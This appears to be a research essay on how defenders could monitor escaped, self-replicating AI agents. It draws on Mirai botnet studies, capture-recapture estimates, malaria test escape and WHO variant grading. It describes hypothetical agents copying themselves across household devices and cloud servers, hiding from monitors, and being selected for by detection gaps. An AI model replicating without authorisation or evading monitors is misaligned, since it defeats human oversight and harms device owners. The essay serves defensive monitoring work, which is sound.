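Mirai is the best example of how much outsiders can learn about a population of hostile programs. Antonakakis and colleagues followed it from August 2016 to February 2017, mainly using a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so most of the traffic they receive comes from programs that scan the internet indiscriminately.

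Mirai's scans were easy to recognise. Each packet's sequence number, which is normally random, equalled its destination address. Chance alone should have produced about 86 such packets over the whole study, but the telescope received 116.2 billion.

The researchers could therefore reconstruct the outbreak almost from its first minute, when 834 devices began to scan. The number of devices initially doubled every 75 minutes and reached about 64,500 within 20 hours. It later held steady at 200,000 to 300,000, then peaked briefly at 600,000 before falling to about 100,000.

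Counting internet addresses would have greatly overstated Mirai's size. Over the seven months, 55.4 million addresses sent Mirai's scans, about 90 times the peak number of devices, largely because providers keep giving customers new addresses. The researchers instead counted the hosts scanning at the start of each hour.

They also tracked competing variants. From 1,028 samples of the malware, they extracted the names of the servers that controlled infected devices, and sorted these servers into 33 groups that shared no infrastructure with each other. They then used records from a large American internet provider to count how often its customers' devices looked up each group's servers. The original botnet's servers received the most lookups in late September and early October, but two newer groups overtook them in mid-October. Lookups at one provider are only a rough guide to the variants'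 shares, but they are close to what a monitor of escaped agents would want to measure.

Such a monitor would probably lack several of these advantages. Agents that work out a new way into each machine might not have anything as distinctive as Mirai's sequence numbers, and they might have no control servers to look up. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a population spread across household devices would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off". Such a population would also have no central point to watch, unless the agents depend on a hosted model.

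The telescope worked so well partly because Mirai scanned so many addresses. A device that picked addresses at random, as Mirai did apart from a list of exclusions, would hit one of the telescope's addresses about once in 840 tries, but one of Palisade's ten addresses only once in nearly 400 million. Agents that chose a few promising targets might never touch the telescope, and monitors would need decoys that looked promising to find them.

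A population can also hold steady without sustaining itself. Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 7,500 decoys, 300 million attempted break-ins and a flaw in Mirai's random-number generator to study infections worldwide. It found that Mirai and its variants would die out without a continual supply of new infections from outside. Counting infections alone would not have revealed this. Likewise, a population of agents could look self-sustaining because someone kept restarting it, even if each instance left fewer than one working copy on average.

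### Estimating how many instances nobody has found

Ecologists often estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch have marks. The same method, capture–recapture, works with two lists of instances. Suppose a cloud provider finds 400 instances and a decoy operator finds 300, of which 60 are on both lists. The cloud provider has found 60 of the decoy operator's 300, or 20%. If it has also found 20% of the whole population, its 400 instances imply a total of 2,000:

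$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{400\times300}{60}=2{,}000$$

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the overlap. The two lists contain 640 different instances, so about 1,360 are still undiscovered. Because the overlap is small, the estimate of the total population is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1,600 to 2,400.

The calculation needs only three totals, so the two organisations don't have to exchange their lists. Cryptographic methods let two parties learn how many entries their lists share without learning anything else about each other's list. But both parties have to identify instances in the same way. If address changes hid 20 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise to 3,000.

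The estimate also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an instance more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption could easily fail, even if both organisations work separately. For example, the true total might be 2,000 instances, half of them noisy ones that attack many machines and half quiet ones.

| | Noisy instances found | Quiet instances found | Length of list |
|---|---|---|---|
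| First source | 35% | 5% | 400 |
| Second source, if it also finds mostly noisy instances | 25% | 5% | 300 |
| Second source, if it finds mostly quiet instances | 5% | 25% | 300 |

If both sources find mostly noisy instances, the expected overlap is 90 and the estimate is only about 1,330. If the second source finds mostly quiet ones, the expected overlap is 30 and the estimate is 4,000. The lists are equally long in both cases, so monitors can't detect the problem from their lengths. If the sources shared tips, that would also increase the overlap and make the population look smaller.

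One remedy is to make a separate estimate for each kind of instance. In the table, this gives the correct figure of 1,000 noisy and 1,000 quiet instances either way. It works only if someone knows which differences matter and can sort the instances by them. A third list can help reveal dependence between the first two, but no number of lists will reveal instances that cannot appear on any of them.

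Data from Çetin and colleagues allow a rough trial of the method. Over about ten months, the security organisation Shadowserver identified 658 addresses in the provider's networks as infected with Mirai, and a separate set of decoys identified 512. Together they found 889 different addresses, 281 of which appeared in both sets. That overlap suggests a total of about 1,200. Since Shadowserver also uses decoys, the two sources probably tended to find the same devices, so 1,200 is more likely too low than too high. The estimate covers all addresses infected at any time during those ten months, not the number infected at once.

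No published work appears to have used capture–recapture on AI agents. Palisade's 14 detections would be far too few for the method, even with a second list for comparison.

### What partial coverage does to a family tree

If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of discovering each instance, it has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of finding both a parent and its copy. In a population of 10,000 instances, it would find about 1,000 instances but only about 100 of the links between parents and copies. It would find all three members of a grandparent-parent-copy chain in one case per 1,000, on average. To find half of the links, it would need to discover about 71% of the instances.

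Coverage of 10% isn't unusually bad. On a typical day, Çetin and colleagues could use a network telescope to detect about 150 infected addresses in the provider's consumer network. The decoys and Shadowserver each detected only around 10% as many, yet the provider relied on Shadowserver alone to decide whom to notify.

A monitor can find more links between parents and their copies if the instances it sees are concentrated in one place rather than scattered. Suppose a cloud company hosts 10% of the instances, can identify all of them, and 80% of their copies stay on its servers. It would then see both ends of 8% of all links, compared with 1% if it saw a random 10% of instances. But these links would mostly involve copies that stayed put, so the company would learn little about how the population moved to new places.

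### How many parents a comparison needs

The number of parents needed to show that one variant leaves more copies than another depends on how much the number of copies varies between instances. For two variants with averages μ_A and μ_B and variances σ_A² and σ_B², the approximate number of parents needed from each is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5% when the variants are equal (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Instances that leave no copies count as parents here too.

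Suppose, as before, that A averages 1.5 copies and B averages 1.8. If copying events happened independently at a steady rate, the number of copies would follow a Poisson distribution, and each variance would equal the average. The formula then gives 7.85 × 3.3/0.09, or about 290 per variant, the figure given earlier for the laboratory comparison.

A few instances may well do most of the copying, however. One that gets into a large cloud account might start hundreds of copies, while most others start none. Epidemiologists describe this kind of unevenness with a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is

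$$\sigma^2=\mu+\frac{\mu^2}{k}$$

A smaller k means more unequal copying. With k = 0.2 and an average of 1.5, about 65% of instances leave no copies, compared with 22% under the Poisson distribution. The variances rise to 12.75 and 18, so the comparison needs about 2,700 parents per variant. Nobody has estimated k for AI agents outside the laboratory, so monitors can't yet tell which figure is closer to the truth.

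Undiscovered copies raise the requirement further:

| How copies are distributed | Parents needed per variant if the monitor finds every copy | If it finds 10% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly (Poisson) | 290 | 2,900 |
| Very unevenly (k = 0.2) | 2,700 | 5,300 |

If the monitor also finds only 10% of the parents, about 29,000 instances of each variant must exist for it to get enough data in the even case, and about 53,000 in the uneven one. Large advantages are much easier to detect. If B left 3.0 copies instead of 1.8, and the monitor found every copy, about 16 parents per variant would be enough in the even case and 210 in the uneven one.

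Uneven coverage distorts these counts as it distorts family trees, and more data won't correct it. If A and B each leave an average of 1.5 copies, but the monitor finds 10% of A's copies and 12% of B's, it will count 0.15 copies per A and 0.18 per B. It would get the same counts if it found 10% of both and B really did leave more copies, 1.8 to A's 1.5.

A monitor that can't link parents to copies can still follow B's share of the population, and the longer it waits, the smaller the samples it needs. To detect the rise from 10% to 11.8% after one generation, it would need random samples of about 4,900 instances before and after. After four generations, when B's share would be about 19%, 250 in each sample would be enough. After 12 generations, when B's share would be about 50%, it would need about 20 in each. These figures allow for chance in sampling but not for drift in the population itself.

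### How long the evidence takes

On cheap household devices, each copy takes 71 to 150 hours to set up, so the 12 generations in which B goes from 10% to 50% take at least 36 to 75 days. The actual time would be longer because each instance also has to find and break into new devices.

The first comparison would be slow even if every company cooperated and monitors had perfect coverage. If B begins as a single instance and grows 1.8-fold per generation, it takes about ten generations, or 30 to 63 days, to reach 290 instances. Until then, too few instances of B would exist to provide enough data.

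A slow-growing population at least leaves time to respond. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that self-copying AI systems might take days to double in number, compared with 75 minutes for the Mirai botnet.

Agents that copied only their text files and used a hosted model could reproduce much faster. If a generation took an hour, B would go from 10% to 50% in half a day and reach 90% after a full day. Daily reports would show B as rare one day and dominant the next. Monitors would need records timestamped to the minute, and defenders would have to decide what to do before the statistical evidence was complete.

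### Whether internet providers can clear infected devices

There is good evidence that internet providers can clear ordinary malware from household devices. In an experiment from November 2017 to April 2018, Çetin and colleagues randomly assigned customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, limiting them to 41 approved websites and a page explaining how to fix the problem. It emailed the second group and notified the third only after 14 days.

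| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine cut the share still infected from 26% to 8%. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference is wide, from about 3 to 33 points. Emails made no detectable difference. The researchers watched for another 21 days and reclassified any customer whose infection reappeared, to avoid counting a device as clean when it had only gone quiet.

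La Nouvelle Tribune's report on Anthropic's October trials mentions this result as something defenders could build on. Cleaning up infected devices might work even better against slow AI agents than it did against Mirai. Mirai can infect many other devices during a median infection of 26 hours, but a 71-hour set-up takes much longer than that. And if a copy needs 15 TV boxes, each holding part of the model, losing one box stops it until the agent finds a replacement. If owners or providers independently clean only 10% of the boxes, the chance that a given copy keeps all 15 is about 21%.

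However, the 74% that recovered without notification probably did so largely because restarting a device removes Mirai. Restarting would not remove an agent that could survive it. Quarantine also depends on someone detecting the infection, and the provider in the study learned only of infections that Shadowserver reported.

### When detection favours what it misses

Malaria testing is a well-studied parallel for how defenders affect which variants spread. The most common rapid tests for the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* detect a protein called HRP2. Some parasites have lost the gene for it, *hrp2*, so the tests can miss them. A patient who tests negative may get no treatment, which leaves the parasites in the blood longer and gives them more chances to infect mosquitoes. Their offspring inherit the deletion, and the more clinics rely on these tests, the greater the advantage it gives them.

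Testing may not have caused every rise in these parasites. In Peru they became common even though clinics relied mainly on microscopes, so chance or some other cause must have played a part. Similarly, if a variant of agents became common while defenders were missing it, their failure to detect it might not be the reason it spread.

Suppose that variants A and B would each make two working copies if left alone, but defenders find and remove 40% of As and only 10% of Bs before they copy themselves. A then makes 1.2 copies on average and B makes 1.8. B grows from 10% to 50% of the population in five to six generations, although it is no better at copying than A.

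Much of this change would not show in the defenders' own figures. When B makes up half of the population, only 20% of the instances they find are Bs. If a shortage of machines keeps the population at 1,000 instances, the number they find per generation falls from 370 to 250, which they might reasonably take as a sign that they are winning.

The features defenders target also affect what evolves. If they block every agent whose harness the decoys identify, lineages that use a different harness will make up more of the population. If they clean up only the customers of a few internet providers, most surviving instances will be with other providers, perhaps where monitors have worse coverage. Agents might also hide deliberately, which would make monitors' counts too low.

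Health authorities retest a sample of malaria patients with a method that doesn't depend on HRP2. The World Health Organization advises countries to change tests if missing genes cause the usual one to miss more than 5% of symptomatic *falciparum* cases. Defenders could likewise keep a second detection method that relies on different signs, and use it only for measurement. In the example, they would learn from a random sample of agents found this way that the main detector missed 63% of instances at first and 75% once B had reached half of the population. They would then know that the number of agents had not fallen, even though detections had.

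## Judging a population from several signals at once

An observer who has readings for all four signs still has to decide what they mean together.

| Sign | What the observer measures | Least data needed | Commonest false positive | Precondition or selection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converging copying methods | A fall in the effective number of methods | About 100 copying events in each of two periods | Instances of one model choose the same method separately | Neither, though a standard method can make heredity more faithful |
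| Inherited files | How much more alike parents and copies are than random pairs | A few dozen pairs, with parentage known from other records | Parent and copy download the same template | A precondition: copies inherit differences |
| Traceable lineages | Who started whom, and how many edits fit one tree | Records from both parent and copy for every link | Borrowed text looks like descent | A precondition at most: instances have parents |
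| Heritable differences in spread | Working copies left by each variant, and by its copies | About 290 parents per variant, if one leaves 1.5 copies and the other 1.8 | One variant has better hosts | Selection, if the difference recurs under equal conditions |

These minimums assume random samples, and the figure of 290 also assumes that copying is fairly even and that the observer finds every copy.

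Researchers have tried parts of this on AI systems, but nobody appears to have measured all four signs in one population of agents.

### Why the signs don't add up to a score

Counting signs is a poor way to judge how Darwinian a population is, because each sign should be weighted by how much more common it is in populations under selection than in others. Suppose copying methods converge in 60% of populations under selection and 50% of the rest, while a repeatable heritable difference in spread appears in 80% of populations under selection and 2% of the rest. An observer who starts out 10% confident that selection is happening should become 12% confident after seeing only convergence, but 82% confident after seeing only the difference in spread. These percentages are invented, since there are no known escaped populations to count, but the difference in spread would probably be much stronger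 evidence than convergence in real populations too.

One event can also produce several signs. For example, the developers of an agent framework might publish a series of templates that include a copying script. Copying methods would then converge, copies would resemble their parents, and the successive versions would form a neat tree. A score would count this as three signs, although no variant had gained an advantage.

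On the other hand, the fourth sign can be convincing without the others. If variant B leaves 1.2 times as many copies as variant A at several hosting companies, and does so again on identical machines in a closed laboratory, that is strong evidence of selection, even if copying methods are as varied as ever and most parents are unknown. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), a mathematical study of how to control agents that reproduce, likewise says that demonstrating autonomous Darwinian evolution in a deployed population would require evidence that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants.

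### A worm, a swarm and rival lineages

Three invented populations show how the signs can conflict. The first, a worm, consists of exact copies of one agent and doubles every six hours. In the second, a swarm, instances post every lesson on a shared board, and each new instance loads the latest notes from it. In the third, made up of rival lineages, instances read only the notes they got from their parents. The variants in this third population are A and B from the earlier examples. Defenders shut down a third of all its new copies at random, so A leaves 1.0 working copies on average and B leaves 1.2. A generation takes two days in both the swarm and the rival lineages.

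| Measurement | Worm | Swarm | Rival lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 50 to 205,000 instances in 3 days | 100 to 5,300 in 20 days | 1,000 to 1,800 in 24 days |
| Effective number of copying methods | 1.0 throughout | Falls from 6.0 to 1.3 | 3.1 throughout |
| File similarity: parents and copies / random pairs | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.45 |
| Parents known from start-up records | 90% | 60% | 15% |
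| Pairs of edits that conflict | No edits | 35% | 1% |
| Copies left by the best variant relative to the rest, on identical machines | Only one variant | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Suppose an observer gives a population one point for each of these signs: the effective number of methods is below 1.5, copies score at least 0.75 for similarity to their parents, most parents are known, and there is a heritable difference in spread. The worm and the swarm get three points each, while the rival lineages, the only population in which selection is happening, get two.

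The worm's family tree would be large and fairly complete, but its branches would all be identical. The swarm is easier to misread. Its instances leave an average of 1.2 copies each at the start and 1.8 by the tenth generation. Every lineage improves at once, so the Price equation would attribute the whole improvement to transmission, but someone who watched only the average might well mistake the rise for natural selection. Copies resemble their parents barely more than they resemble other instances, because they all read the same board.

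Among the rival lineages, the excess similarity between parents and copies is 64% of the maximum possible, and nearly all the edits fit a single family tree. B rises from 10% to 50% in 12 generations at each of three cloud companies, and it keeps its advantage in the laboratory. This population is much closer than the other two to Godfrey-Smith's paradigm case of a Darwinian population.

### Darwinian character and danger

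The worm would still be the most urgent problem. If it didn't run out of machines, it would pass three million instances on the fourth day, all capable of the same harm. The rival lineages would take 72 days to reach 72,000.

The rival lineages would become more urgent with time, because the population grows faster as B spreads. It grows by 2% per generation at first, by 10% once B makes up half of it, and by 18% when B reaches 90%, although neither variant has changed. Cadotte shows that selection can likewise push a population's average rate of unauthorised reproduction above a safety limit while every agent's own rate stays fixed. A low growth figure should therefore be checked often if the population contains variants that spread at different rates.

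The swarm could become the most capable of the three without any selection. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents took about 88 hours, sharing intermediate findings and building on the promising ones. They worked for OpenAI, but an escaped swarm could pool its discoveries in much the same way.

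An escaped population can grow even when all its lineages are dying out. Cadotte analyses how this happens when unauthorised copies leave fewer than one successor each on average, but an expanding authorised population keeps producing more of them. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, its fleet grows by 10% per generation, and copies equal to 1% of the fleet escape each generation. If escaped instances leave an average of 0.5 successors each, there are 100 escaped instances after one generation and about 1,640 after 24. Few lineages last long enough to accumulate useful changes, so the population is only weakly Darwinian. Defenders would achieve more by stopping the escapes than by hunting for the fittest variant.

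Conversely, a strongly Darwinian population could be fairly harmless for a long time. For example, lineages might compete for spare time on abandoned test servers and get steadily better at fitting into small amounts of memory. To judge the danger, defenders would need to know how many instances there are, what they can do, and how hard they are to remove.

### How the World Health Organization grades variants

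Public health agencies had to make similar judgements about SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. New variants kept outgrowing old ones, but most did not cause worse disease. In the first definitions from the World Health Organization, WHO (2021) set a fairly low threshold for a "variant of interest", so as not to miss important variants, and a high one for a "variant of concern", so that limited resources went where they mattered most. WHO's *Updated working definitions and primary actions for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2023) has three grades:

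| Grade | Growth advantage | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Variant under monitoring | Early signals, possibly in only one WHO region | Genetic changes that may affect the virus, with unclear consequences |
| Variant of interest | An advantage in more than one region, with a rising share | Genetic changes predicted or known to matter, and rising cases or other signs of an emerging risk |
| Variant of concern | As for a variant of interest | Moderate or high confidence in worse disease, a substantial impact on health systems, or much less effective vaccines |

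A growth advantage alone isn't enough to classify a variant as a variant of concern. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control expects a growth advantage at all three of its grades, which ECDC (2023) separates by the strength of the evidence and the likely effect on the epidemic.

Requiring a variant of interest to gain in several regions helps to rule out luck. *A public health perspective of SARS-CoV-2 evolution and surveillance strategies in Germany* explains that a variant may spread faster because of its own properties or by chance, and makes confirmation in different regions part of the first stage of risk assessment. Agreement among three cloud companies helps to rule out luck for the rival lineages in the same way.

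WHO's risk assessment of the variant NB.1.8.1 weighed its growth against other evidence. The variant rose from 2.5% to 10.7% of sequenced viruses worldwide between the weeks of 31 March and 21 April 2025, a gain of about 0.5 per week on the log-odds scale. WHO (2025) rated the risk from this growth advantage as moderate, the risks from immune escape and severity as low, and the overall risk as low. It separately rated its confidence in each of the first three judgements, also as low. There were only 518 sequences, the variant's expansion was recent, and some regions had not detected it. No studies had examined how ill it made people, and countries were sending WHO much less data on hospital admissions than before, which made trends in severe illness hard to interpret.

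Better evidence of growth doesn't necessarily raise the overall rating. In 2023, WHO had high confidence that another variant, EG.5, posed a moderate risk through its growth advantage, according to CIDRAP's *WHO issues standing recommendations for COVID, details Omicron EG.5 variant risk*. UN News' *COVID-19* (2023) reports that WHO still called the overall risk low, while warning that EG.5 might spread globally. WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026) describes XFG as the world's predominant variant, though XFG was classed only as a variant under monitoring, the lowest grade.

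### Where the comparison with a virus fails

*An updated framework for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2024) suggests adapting WHO's system to other respiratory diseases. Adapting it to software would be a much bigger step, and nobody appears to have tried it on AI agents.

The worm would get no grade, because WHO grades variants by comparing them with one another and the worm has only one. That gap mattered little for COVID-19, since everybody already knew the virus was dangerous. Defenders facing escaped agents would need to judge the whole population as well as its variants.

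People monitoring escaped agents would also have less evidence of harm than people tracking a virus. Hospitals can count severe cases and deaths, but an agent might do nothing harmful for weeks and then cause harm by following a new line in its notes. Laboratories share virus sequences through a common database, whereas agents' files would be scattered among companies and private owners who might have no agreed way of comparing them.

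Collecting several signals can also be too slow. For the COVID-19 variant EG.5, WHO (2023) allowed one to four weeks for countries to share data on growth, two to four for antibody tests and four to twelve for a comparison of severity. If agents reproduced every hour, they would go through 672 generations in four weeks.

A grade also wouldn't predict a sudden, large change. *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments* calls the emergence of variants with large genetic changes "neither predicted nor predictable". A lineage of agents could change greatly in a day by installing a stronger model. Defenders could still copy WHO's practice of rating spread, harm and confidence separately, which doesn't depend on the biology.

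### What defenders could do at each grade

A variant of agents could be graded "under monitoring" when its files contain a change that might affect copying and it seems to be gaining on other variants in one place. WHO also allows this grade for a virus variant that has unusually many mutations but is too rare for a growth estimate, if there is evidence of community spread in at least two countries within two to four weeks. For agents, heavily rewritten files at two unrelated hosting companies might be enough.

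At this grade the main task is to preserve evidence. Before shutting a machine down, defenders could copy the agent's files and the contents of the machine's memory, which a restart might erase, and store the copies where no code can run. They should also save a random selection of ordinary instances, because a variant's share of the population can't be estimated from the strangest ones alone.

Companies could also share hashes of the files, which are short codes calculated from their contents. Two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they hold the same file without exchanging it. But changing one character changes an ordinary hash completely, so comparing hashes of whole files would miss many of the rival lineages, though it would find every instance of the worm. Hashing each five-word phrase would work better. Notes of 8,000 words contain 7,996 such phrases, and replacing one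 word changes at most five of them, so related files would still have nearly all their hashes in common. Somebody could guess short, common phrases from their hashes, so companies would still need to limit who sees the hashes.

If the variant gains at several unrelated hosting companies, it could become a variant of interest, and defenders would have reason to start the slower work of tracing its lineage. They could ask those companies for start-up records, look for the first instance with the new trait, and find siblings that lack it for a fair comparison. Tracing the lineage might also reveal that a person had started the variant separately at each company. Defenders could also begin tests on identical machines.

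Defenders should call a variant one of concern only if they have at least moderate confidence that it does more damage than others, overwhelms the people responding to it, or defeats the usual means of removal. They should then check whether removals favour it by comparing its share among removed instances with its share in an independent sample. Suppose variants A and B each make up half of a population of 1,000, and each instance would leave two copies in the next generation if no one removed any. If defenders remove 40% of As and 10% of Bs in each generation, the population reaches about 10,700 after five generations, mostly B. If they remove 25% of both, the population is the same size after one generation but only about 7,600 after five.

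Defenders shouldn't wait for a grade before removing the worm. Its instances are all identical, so saving a few would be enough, and one hash would identify the rest. With the swarm, defenders could copy the board before closing it, because it holds most of what the agents have learned. Closing the board might lead instances to keep their own notes and pass them only to their copies. That would probably slow the swarm's improvement, but it could also make the swarm more Darwinian, so defenders would then need to look for variants.
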